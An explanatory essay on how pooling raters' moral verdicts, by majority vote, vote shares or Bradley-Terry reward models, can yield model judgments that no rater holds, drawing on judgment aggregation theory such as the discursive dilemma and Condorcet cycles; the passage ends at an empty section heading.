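# Whether a Model Trained on Pooled Moral Verdicts Holds a View That No Rater Endorses

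## What does it mean to say that a model's moral outlook is nobody's view?

Some AI systems answer moral questions. A user describes a situation, such as reading a partner's private messages, and the system labels it wrong, acceptable or rude. Developers often build these systems by collecting judgments from many people, merging them, and training a model to reproduce the result. Scholars who study courts and committees have known for decades that merging judgments can produce a combination of positions that no member of a committee accepts, and that under some procedures a committee can adopt a position that all its members reject. A model trained on merged judgments might therefore give answers that, taken together, match the views of none of the people who supplied the judgments. This claim can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

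Delphi is a well-known experimental system of this kind, built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments about everyday situations, primarily from educated, white people in the United States. Delphi labels "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its output matched the crowdworkers' answer on 92.8% of the examples the researchers had held back from training. They released the judgments as a record of what particular people think, without endorsing them as correct. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the online demonstration received more than four million queries.

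### From a rater to a trained model

Suppose a customer notices that a cashier has given them too much change, and leaves with the money. A developer asks three people, Amira, Ben and Chloe, whether this is wrong. Each of them is a *rater* (many researchers say "annotator"), a person whose moral judgments a developer collects to train a model. Amira and Ben say it is wrong. Chloe says it is not, because she thinks a shop should bear the cost of its own mistakes. Each answer is a *verdict*, a yes-or-no or comparative answer to one moral question.

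To get a single answer to train on, the developer needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's verdicts into one collective verdict. Majority vote gives "wrong", which becomes the *label*, the answer attached to the training example. The label does not record Chloe's dissent. Majority vote is the standard way to settle such disagreements, but *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises it for treating disagreement as noise and so silencing minority perspectives. The developer could instead preserve the split by recording that two in three raters said "wrong".

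Another option is to discard questions that raters disagree on. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* when they built ETHICS, a widely reused dataset of more than 130,000 examples. They paid online workers to write short moral scenarios, had other workers label each one again, and discarded those with low agreement. For longer scenarios, they used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. That threshold would have excluded the question about the change.

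The developer then trains the model on the scenario and its label, along with thousands of others, by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that each label becomes a more probable output for its text. Later, a user types in a new scenario in which a cash machine pays out twenty dollars too much and the customer keeps it. The model outputs "wrong" because the text resembles other texts that carried that label. Amira might agree, but Ben might not if he objected to the first case because the cashier would have to make up the shortfall. Neither they nor any other rater voted on the new case.

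Chatbots usually reach their moral answers by a longer route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank several of a language model's outputs by a criterion such as harmlessness. If several raters ranked the same outputs, the developer aggregates their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

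The scoring step has a simple mathematical core. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to train a function *U* that scores scenarios by how pleasant they are, from pairs that workers had ranked. If *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario of a pair, the training procedure minimises

−log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

This quantity is large when the function scores the rejected scenario well above the preferred one, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred scenario's lead grows. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, with a preferred and a rejected output in place of the two scenarios. The reward model then gives each output one number, whatever the raters disagreed about. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) describes this as a single signal that "ostensibly represents human judgment".

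A verdict in the training data may not be the rater's own opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank scenarios from the perspective of a typical person in the United States. Coyne notes that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered raters' questions about difficult cases and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Labels like these are, at least in part, raters' guesses about someone else's view.

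### What would count as a match

Comparing a model's outlook with a person's takes more than a single answer from each. It takes a *judgment set*, which is all the verdicts that one person, group or model gives on a list of connected questions. A model will give a verdict on every question in the list, but raters seldom do. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) analyses tweets that 23 raters marked for the moral values each message expressed. Most tweets went to only three or four of the raters, and some groups of raters had no tweets in common. In a case like this, no rater's recorded verdicts could match a model's complete set, because no rater answered all the questions. A more informative comparison is with the verdicts a rater would have given on the whole list, but training data alone seldom contain them.

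A high rate of agreement with the labels also doesn't show that a model shares the raters' view, because their reasons may differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three raters judge each of 500 items selected from ETHICS. It used the majority label as a point of comparison and explicitly not as moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched that label on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The reasons diverged more. On everyday moral questions, raters and models that judged an act wrong also picked the principles it violated from a list of ten that included harm, justice and promise-keeping. The paper measured overlap as the number of principles both parties picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked. Overlap was 0.42 among the raters, 0.69 among the three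 commercial models, and only 0.35 between raters and models (including four smaller open ones).

A model can agree with the majority on most cases and still give reasons that the majority did not give. This makes its outlook a different view only if the connected questions include questions about reasons. If they do, it is much harder for the model's answers to match any one person's set of judgments.

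### How a committee can hold a position its members do not

A group's official position can differ from what its members think. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of a jury whose members have all seen evidence that proves the defendant guilty, and all believe he is guilty. The judge rules that evidence inadmissible and tells the jurors to ignore it. Without it they would think him innocent, so they follow the instruction and agree on "not guilty". The jury has reached its position properly, even though every juror privately thinks it is false.

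His hiring committee gets to a similar place by compromise. Three members rank four candidates, with 1 as the best:

| | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

After talking it over, the members present Caleb as the best candidate, though none of them thinks he is, perhaps because he is the only one nobody ranked last. If the rule had been to add up the ranks and choose the lowest total, they would have hired Agnes, the first choice of two members. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from the aggregation rule. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* makes the general point that there is no fact about what a group thinks in aggregate until someone has fixed the rule for combining its members' attitudes.

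A court's majority verdicts can be logically inconsistent. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) presents a case in which three judges vote on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. A majority can answer yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third. Theorists call this conflict between majority rule and consistency the discursive dilemma.

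### Five claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a trained model's moral outlook is nobody's view could be making any of these claims:

1. The model's judgment set matches no rater's. Call this an *unheld set*.
2. At least one of the model's verdicts is a verdict that every rater rejects. Call this an *unheld verdict*.
3. The model is an agent, something with beliefs and goals of its own that it acts on.
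4. The model is a group agent, and the raters are its members.
5. The model therefore fails to represent human values.

A few of these claims imply others. If no rater holds one of the model's verdicts, then no rater holds the whole set. Likewise, every group agent is an agent. But you can't work down the list by logic alone, because each claim can be true while the next is false.

A model can give a set of verdicts that nobody holds in full, even if each verdict has overwhelming support. Suppose the same crowd votes on 20 posts, with exactly 95% agreement on each, the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues set for their Reddit posts. If a different twentieth of the crowd dissents each time, everyone will have dissented once by the last post. No voter then shares all the judgments of a model that reproduces the 20 labels. Those judgments don't contradict one another, and most people would probably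 find them quite ordinary.

An unheld verdict does not require an agent. Pettigrew imagines a factory where 100 people watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each person doubts the result of a different test, so for any given test, 99 of the 100 accept that the batch passed. If we change the story so that each person is convinced the batch failed the test they doubted, all 100 reject the claim that the batch is safe. A spreadsheet that counts votes test by test and then combines the results will still return "safe", a verdict nobody holds, even though the spreadsheet has no beliefs or goals.

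We can also imagine an AI system that is an agent but does not have its raters as members. Suppose that a driverless car is an agent, and that its manufacturer trained it partly on raters' verdicts about considerate driving. The raters have long since moved on to other work and take no part in the car's decisions on the road. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List holds that people often constitute a group agent, as judges constitute a court, whereas their relation to an AI system is typically only causal. He compares the people who make such a system to parents, who strongly influence their adult child but are not parts of the child. Whether a moral model is an agent is a separate question from whether its raters are ever more than causes of it.

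If a model's outlook is nobody's view, it doesn't follow that the outlook fails to represent human values, but readers tend to miss this when the two claims are joined by "therefore". Suppose the raters form a standing council that meets, votes, hears complaints and revises the instructions that govern a model, and that the council and model together amount to a group agent with the raters as members. Suppose also that the public chose the council by lot, supports how it works and accepts its rulings, including those that many people would have decided differently. The group agent's outlook may be no single member's view, and it could still have a good claim to represent the public's values.

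The strength of that claim depends on what it means to accept a verdict. A person gives a verdict *direct endorsement* when she accepts it as correct. She gives it *procedural endorsement* when she accepts it as the result of a procedure she supports, even if she would have given the opposite verdict.

A model can also fail to represent human values when none of the other four claims is true. A model that copied Chloe's verdicts on every question would match her view exactly but would be a poor guide to anyone else's. Agreement among many raters doesn't solve the problem either. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, gives the example of hostility towards Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model trained on crowdsourced judgments there could inherit that hostility, and many of its raters would agree with it.

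## How can raters' combined verdicts form a set that no rater accepts?

Combined verdicts can depart from the raters' own views to three degrees. The set may be consistent but match no rater's full set of views. It may contradict itself, so that nobody with consistent views could accept it. Or it may include a verdict that no rater holds. All of this can happen even if the raters are careful and honest and nobody miscounts the votes. If a developer settles a long list of yes-or-no questions by majority, the first result is close to inevitable, but the other two, which are more serious, arise only when the questions are logically connected.

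### A set that matches nobody's

Suppose a rater agrees with the majority on 70% of moral questions, and that agreeing on one question makes her no more likely to agree on the next. The probability that she agrees on all of *k* questions is 0.7^*k*, which is about 2.8% for 10 questions and about 2 in 100 million for 50. With 100 such raters answering independently, the chance that at least one matches the majority on every question is about 94% for 10 questions, but still only about 2 in a million for 50.

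Real raters also produce sets of majority verdicts that none of them accepts. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often three people agreed about the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas. On one of the two decisions they marked for each dilemma, each pair agreed 65% to 68% of the time. If each dilemma offered two options, all three agreed on 49 dilemmas, and each person was outvoted on 16 to 19 of the others. Each therefore sided with the majority more than 80% of the time, but none of them holds all 100 majority verdicts.

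The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people who agree on one moral question tend to agree on related ones. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes an extreme case in which an odd number of people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. The person in the middle is always in the majority, so the collective set is the same as hers. Moral views would have to be very orderly for this to hold over a long and varied list of questions.

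A set of combined verdicts that no rater accepts shouldn't trouble anyone by itself. Elections can produce such sets too, and people who accept majority rule don't expect to be on the winning side of every vote. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that when people vote on three propositions, the winning combination of results can be the one that the fewest people voted for. They also examined images of about 1.8 million Los Angeles county ballots from November 1990, when there were 28 statewide propositions, and found that no voter had chosen the winning combination. They call this "no great surprise", since there are about 268 million ways to answer yes or no to 28 questions, and anyone who skipped a question could not match the result.

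A mismatch between the combined outcome and voters' own choices matters more when the questions are related. Three of the Los Angeles propositions asked voters to approve borrowing for environmental projects. Majorities approved the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, while 26% approved all three and 25% rejected all three. Brams and colleagues call the resulting policy "somewhat of a hodgepodge".

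The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, have a way to say what is wrong with a hodgepodge. They imagine three judges, each with a different theory of free speech, ruling on three laws:

| | Ban on false advertising | Ban on leaflets in public places | Ban on corporate campaigning in referendums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | uphold | uphold | strike down |
| Judge B | strike down | strike down | strike down |
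| Judge C | uphold | strike down | uphold |
| Majority | uphold | strike down | strike down |

A court's rulings, taken together, can differ from those that any of its judges would make. If each judge votes the same way whenever a case recurs, the court will also decide it the same way, so its rulings are *consistent*. They may still lack what Kornhauser and Sager call *coherence*, which requires that rulings follow from a small number of principles that fit together. For example, the court's rulings might not follow from any theory of free speech, even if each judge's do. A set of moral verdicts that no rater holds deserves concern when it lacks coherence, because then nobody could give a unified set of reasons for it.

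### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose an employee tells her manager that a colleague has epilepsy, and the colleague loses his job as a delivery driver. A developer asks Amira, Ben and Chloe whether the employee is to blame. All three accept that a person is blameworthy for an act if and only if it caused serious harm (H) and had no adequate justification (J). Ben thinks the safety of other road users justified telling the manager. Chloe thinks the harm wasn't serious, because the driver soon found a job he liked better.

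| | Serious harm? (H) | No adequate justification? (J) | Blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater has applied the shared principle correctly, but the majority verdicts violate it. A majority accepts each of the two conditions for blame, yet a majority also rejects blame. No rater could accept all three verdicts without giving up the principle.

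This is the discursive dilemma again, with blame in place of liability for breach of contract. The developer must either accept contradictory labels or overrule the majority on at least one question. The majorities conflict because they consist of different people. Amira and Ben form the majority on harm, Amira and Chloe form the majority on justification, and only Amira belongs to both. As List and Pettit explain, the conflict arises when the people who accept all the premises are a minority of the group.

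There are two obvious ways to get a consistent answer about blame. In a *premise-driven procedure*, the raters vote on H and J, and the developer derives the conclusion from the results. The employee is then blameworthy. In a *conclusion-driven procedure*, the raters reason privately and vote only on blame, and she is not blameworthy. This procedure avoids contradiction by giving no collective verdict on H or J. The premise-driven procedure gives a complete set of answers, which in this case is exactly Amira's, although the other two raters reject its conclusion.

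The contradiction can arise even when raters disagree about the principle. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three climate experts. The first expects greenhouse gases to pass a certain level by 2050, believes this would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, and so expects the ice to disappear. The second also expects gases to pass that level but denies that the ice would disappear. The third accepts the link between gases and ice but expects lower emissions, and so expects the ice to remain. A majority therefore accepts that gases will pass the level, a majority accepts that the ice will disappear if they do, and a majority denies that the ice will disappear. Raters who disagree about whether unjustified harm is enough for blame could collectively contradict themselves in the same way.

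Nor does it help, in general, to collect numbers and average them. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. Each expert multiplies correctly:

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
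| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The averages in the first two columns imply a total of 3,090 billion, which is not the average in the third. The medians don't match either, since the first two imply 2,756 billion and the third is 2,900 billion. A developer would face the same problem after asking raters how likely a harm was, how bad it would have been, and how much harm to expect on balance, if the third answer should be the product of the first two.

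Vote shares on yes-or-no questions are consistent with one another. Two thirds of the raters accept that the employee caused serious harm, two thirds that she had no adequate justification, and one third that she is blameworthy. The contradiction appears only when the developer rounds each share to a single label.

### A verdict that every rater rejects

We can add a third condition for blame, that the person could have foreseen a risk of harm (F). Ben and Chloe think the employee could have. Amira thinks the employee couldn't have, because the company had always moved drivers with medical conditions to desk jobs. All three accept that a person is blameworthy if and only if H, J and F are all true.

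| | Serious harm? (H) | No adequate justification? (J) | Foreseeable risk? (F) | Blameworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three conditions wins by two votes to one. A procedure that derives the verdict from these majorities therefore returns "blameworthy". Amira, Ben and Chloe all reject that verdict, although each accepts two of the conditions for it.

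This example has the same structure as one in List and Pettit. The three employees of an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective, and they could bear the loss of pay. One employee doubts the first condition, another the second, and another the third, so each condition passes by two votes to one. If the votes on the conditions decide the matter, the employees will give up the pay rise even though all three voted against doing so.

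Majority votes can produce this result only when there are at least three premises. With two, the majority that accepts H and the majority that accepts J must share at least one rater, because each contains more than half the raters. That rater accepts both premises and so accepts the conclusion. With three premises, each pair of majorities still overlaps, but there may be no rater who belongs to all three.

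In a large group, the conclusion will usually have some supporters, though perhaps not many. If 70% of raters accept each of three premises, and they judge each one independently, about 34% accept all three. With ten premises, only about 2.8% accept them all and so match the majority on every one. The premise-driven answer is yes in both cases, because a majority accepts each premise.

The problem can also arise when raters weigh considerations against one another instead of following a checklist. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* discusses the Ostrogorski paradox, in which each voter supports the party she agrees with on most issues, but the winning party disagrees with the majority on most issues. Pooling moral judgments can similarly produce a verdict that no rater holds. Suppose that raters call an act acceptable when at least three of five considerations favour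 it. Amira thinks that only the first and second do, Ben only the second and third, and Chloe only the first and third. Each therefore calls the act unacceptable. But the first, second and third considerations each have two supporters, so a developer who takes the majority view of each consideration and then counts will label the act acceptable.

Pooling can produce a verdict that no rater holds when a developer derives some verdicts from others, for example by collecting labels for harm, intention and consent and computing an overall moral label from them. A separate majority vote on every question can't produce such a verdict, because more than half the raters hold each winning verdict.

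### Should reasons or outcomes decide?

The modern study of this problem began with courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager consider a defendant who appeals his conviction on the grounds that the police coerced his confession and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, another accepts only the complaint about the jury, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, both complaints fail by two to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair and would overturn the conviction if they sat alone. Kornhauser and Sager find this result unfair, but they also see a benefit, because a court that settles each issue separately can develop a clear and stable account of what counts as a coerced confession.

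Legal scholars came to call this the *doctrinal paradox*, and the breach-of-contract case became the standard example. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. For legal scholars, the paradox was that two reasonable ways to count the same judges' votes can give opposite results. Kornhauser and Sager argued in *The One and the Many* (1993) that neither way is always better, and proposed that judges in such a case take a "metavote" on which to use.

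Pettit has argued that groups should decide by voting on reasons. As Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe his view in *The Many as One*, a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that require the decision. They reply that this can't be right for every kind of group choice. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both want the best food, but Patricia thinks the bistro has it and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about convenience, and the bistro is closer. If they vote on reasons, quality beats convenience and the rib restaurant beats the bistro on quality, so they go to the rib restaurant. But Patricia and Jane both want to go to the bistro, and it would be odd to tell Jane that her vote doesn't count because she cast it for the wrong reason.

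The choice of restaurant is a matter of *preference*, and each friend is the final authority on what she prefers. Kornhauser and Sager contrast this with a *judgment*, a claim that others can dispute and that may be mistaken. They count moral claims as judgments. If one person holds that every human life is equally valuable and another that nobody need value any life but their own, each thinks the other is wrong, not just different in taste. They acknowledge that many people see values as ultimately preferences, but find that view odd.

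If they are right, the restaurant case doesn't justify a developer in ignoring the reasons behind moral verdicts. But it doesn't follow that the reasons should always take priority over the verdicts. In the case of the employee and the driver, "blameworthy" rests on three majority judgments, any of which could be mistaken. The raters' unanimous rejection of blame is some evidence that at least one of those judgments is wrong. List and Pettit point out that a group can also keep the conclusion and give up a premise.

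### Why a cleverer rule doesn't remove the problem

List and Pettit drew a more general lesson than the lawyers had. A group wants its collective verdicts to respond to its members' verdicts on each question, and it also wants those verdicts to make sense together. They proved that no rule can guarantee both, given some modest-looking conditions. There are four conditions in the version that List gives in his review:

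- **Universal domain.** The rule must give a result for every possible combination of judgment sets, provided that each rater's own set is complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** The result must not depend on who holds which judgment set. If Ben and Chloe exchanged all their verdicts, the collective verdicts would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The collective verdict on a proposition must depend only on the raters' verdicts on that proposition, and it must depend on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same raters accept H as accept J, the rule must accept both or reject both.
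- **Collective rationality.** The collective judgment set must always be complete and consistent. It is complete if, for every proposition on the list, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent if everything in it could be true together.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all four conditions if there are at least two raters and the list includes two independent propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"). In the two-premise example, "the employee is blameworthy" serves as the conjunction.

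That example also provides most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether a rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many raters accept it. H, J, and "the employee is not blameworthy" each have exactly two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the collective set is inconsistent. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, which include "the employee is blameworthy" and "there was no serious harm". Those two are also inconsistent, since blame requires serious harm. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this combination of raters.

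The argument extends to any larger odd number of raters. We can add the extra raters in pairs, where one accepts H, J and blame and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions that caused the problem, so those propositions still have equal support. For an even number of raters, one case is enough: half accept blame and half reject it. The rule must treat "blameworthy" and "not blameworthy" alike, so it accepts both or neither.

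The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee, but for many combinations of raters, a majority vote on each question will still give a consistent set. Developers can also give up one of the theorem's conditions. For example, a premise-driven procedure gives up systematicity by treating conclusions differently from premises. List and Pettit describe systematicity as somewhat more controversial than universal domain and anonymity.

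Later results make the trade-off look starker. List reports that Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006 that if one drops anonymity but keeps the other three conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, which copy one fixed person's complete judgment set. Such a rule always produces a set that one rater accepts, but only because it ignores every other rater.

List also reports a theorem by Mongin that bears directly on verdicts that no rater holds. It requires a rule to decide each basic proposition separately, as a premise-driven procedure does, but allows it to settle compound propositions in another way. The rule must also accept any proposition that every rater accepts. For a certain class of question lists, only dictatorships meet both requirements while always giving complete and consistent results. On such a list, any other rule that decides basic propositions separately and always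 gives complete and consistent results must sometimes reject a proposition that every rater accepts. The kind of problem shown by the verdict against the employee is therefore not limited to majority voting on premises.

### When majority voting is safe

A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them leaves a set that can be. Under the raters' shared principle, "there was serious harm", "there was no adequate justification" and "she is not blameworthy" form such a set, because any two of them are compatible. List states that, in general, taking a separate majority vote on each question can produce inconsistent verdicts if the propositions and their negations include a minimally inconsistent set with three or more members. If every minimally inconsistent set has only two members, the majority verdicts are consistent, at least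 when there are no ties.

If three propositions can't all be true and each of three raters rejects a different one, each proposition wins by two votes to one, although no rater accepts all three. Two incompatible propositions can't both win a majority if every rater is consistent, because any two majorities share at least one rater, who would have to accept both.

Larger majorities make contradictions harder to produce. When *m* propositions can't all be true, every consistent rater rejects at least one of them, so they can't all have the support of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the raters. For three propositions the limit is two thirds, which is the support each had in the case with two conditions for blame. If every verdict has 95% support, the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues required for their Reddit posts, a contradiction needs a minimally inconsistent set of at least 20 propositions.

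Majority verdicts can also be inconsistent when raters compare options. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a later paper with the same main title, relates the theorem to Condorcet's paradox, a much older problem about rankings. Suppose that three raters rank three chatbot replies from best to worst, the first as *x*, *y*, *z*, the second as *y*, *z*, *x*, and the third as *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. The majority preferences form a circle, although no individual rater's do. If we read each comparison as a judgment that one reply is better than another, the circle is a minimally inconsistent set of three judgments.

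Moral datasets usually contain labels for separate scenarios, and these seldom contradict each other logically, because any two scenarios differ in some detail that might matter. The verdicts can contradict each other once raters also judge whether that detail matters. In the earlier example of the customer who keeps the extra change and the one who keeps the extra money from a cash machine, Amira thinks both acts are wrong and sees no moral difference between them. Chloe thinks neither is wrong and also sees no difference. Ben thinks it is wrong to keep the change but not the money from the machine, because only the cashier would have to make up the shortfall himself. The majority holds that the first act is wrong, that the second is not, and that there is no moral difference between them. A developer who collects labels only for the two scenarios will not see the contradiction, and those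 labels will match Ben's.

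## What does a model learn from pooled verdicts?

Unlike a tally of raters' votes, a model trained on those votes also answers questions the raters were never asked. Its answers depend on how the developer encoded the votes for training. Some training targets preserve the split between raters, while others keep only the verdict with the most votes. Reward models reduce many comparisons to one score per output, so a model can end up with a ranking that no rater gave.

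### Vote shares or winning labels

Amira and Ben said it was wrong to keep the extra change, and Chloe said it wasn't. Suppose a model gives the answer "wrong" a probability of *q*. Developers usually train models that choose between labels by minimising *cross-entropy*, which adds a penalty of −log *q* for each vote of "wrong" and −log(1 − *q*) for each vote of "not wrong". If a share *p* of the raters votes "wrong", the average penalty is

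−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). It is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With votes of two to one, training pushes the model towards a probability of 2/3.

If the developer takes a majority vote first, *p* becomes 1 and training pushes *q* towards 1. The target is then the same as for a question on which all three raters agree.

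The developer can supply the vote share or feed in the individual votes one at a time. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the two methods minimise the same expected penalty. They also tested both methods, along with training on majority labels, on 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. On photographs held back from training, the average cross-entropy between the human labels and the model's predictions was 0.505 for sampled votes, 0.510 for vote shares and 0.728 for majority labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues found that, across two text datasets and one image dataset, models trained on vote shares came 32% closer on average to the raters' actual spread of answers than models trained on majority labels, with no significant loss of accuracy. None of these tasks was moral, although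 one dataset recorded how polite people found a message, but the formula for the penalty is the same whatever the question is about.

Vote shares preserve the raters' disagreement, but no rater holds the view that a share expresses. Amira doesn't think it is two-thirds likely that keeping the change was wrong. The figure is an accurate forecast of what a randomly chosen rater would say. But a user may want a single answer, and choosing one can produce contradictions. If the system always outputs the more probable answer, it reproduces the majority verdicts, including any contradictions between them. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it can create new contradictions. In the case of the employee who revealed a colleague's epilepsy, two thirds of the raters saw serious harm, two thirds saw no adequate justification, and one third blamed her. A model that answers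 these three questions in separate conversations, drawing each answer independently, will violate the raters' shared principle about blame 48% of the time (13 in 27).

Keeping only the winner loses even more when raters would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to 107 prompts about value-laden local situations. Three participants judged three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies won majority support, so keeping one winner would discard at least one of them. The researchers think the discarded replies reflect coherent local and cultural outlooks. The 79% figure shows how much a single winner can leave out, but it is weak evidence for such outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would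 produce a figure of about 80%.

### One score for every output

The usual formula for training reward models comes from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*):

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)).

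Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead predicts that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring output. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user has discovered that a friend's husband is having an affair and asks a chatbot what to do. Reply A advises telling the friend. Reply B advises pressing the husband to confess. Reply C advises staying out of it. Three raters rank the replies:

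| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

The first rater thinks the friend should find out as soon as possible. The second thinks only the husband should tell her. The third would rather not interfere, and prefers plain honesty to an ultimatum. The majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

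We can work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from these votes if raters compare each pair equally often. The slope of the training penalty with respect to A's score is

[σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) − 2/3] + [σ(*r*(A) − *r*(C)) − 1/3].

Each bracket contains the predicted vote share minus the actual one. If all three scores are equal, every predicted share is 1/2, so the first bracket is −1/6, the second is +1/6, and the slope is zero. The slopes for B and C are also zero. The penalty reaches its minimum only when the three scores are equal, and their common value doesn't affect the predictions. The trained model therefore gives the three replies equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. This amounts to indifference among the replies, which no rater shares, because each rater ranks them in a definite order.

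The chatbot's behavior then depends on the last step of RLHF, in which the developer makes high-scoring outputs more likely but limits how far the model can drift from its starting version. Halpern and Micha show that, in the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly the developer favors high scores. Equal scores leave the relative probabilities of A, B and C unchanged, so the raters' votes have no effect on which of the three the chatbot gives. Its advice comes from what the language model learned earlier, mostly from text that other people wrote.

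The tie also disappears if raters see some pairs more often than others. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the actual vote shares, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the raters' opinions stay the same but the developer asks them to compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the best scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. This ranks the replies A, C, B, an order that no rater holds and that contradicts two of the three majorities. With β set to 10 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would give reply A about 75% of the time, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

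No other way to assign scores would avoid the problem, because A can't score above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when the majorities contain no such circle. In a simulation with three replies, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produced a circle. If raters draw their rankings independently from the same random process, the chance of at least one circle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. A developer who samples many replies to a contested question therefore shouldn't expect one list of scores to match every majority, though one circle among hundreds of replies may affect very few comparisons.

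A set of *n* outputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise vote shares, but, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, the scores supply only *n* − 1 free numbers. For ten replies, nine numbers have to reproduce 45 vote shares. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested this limit on a small open language model trained on circular preferences. A version that represented each output with several numbers predicted the preferences almost perfectly, and the standard one-number version did much worse.

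### The voting rule inside the training formula

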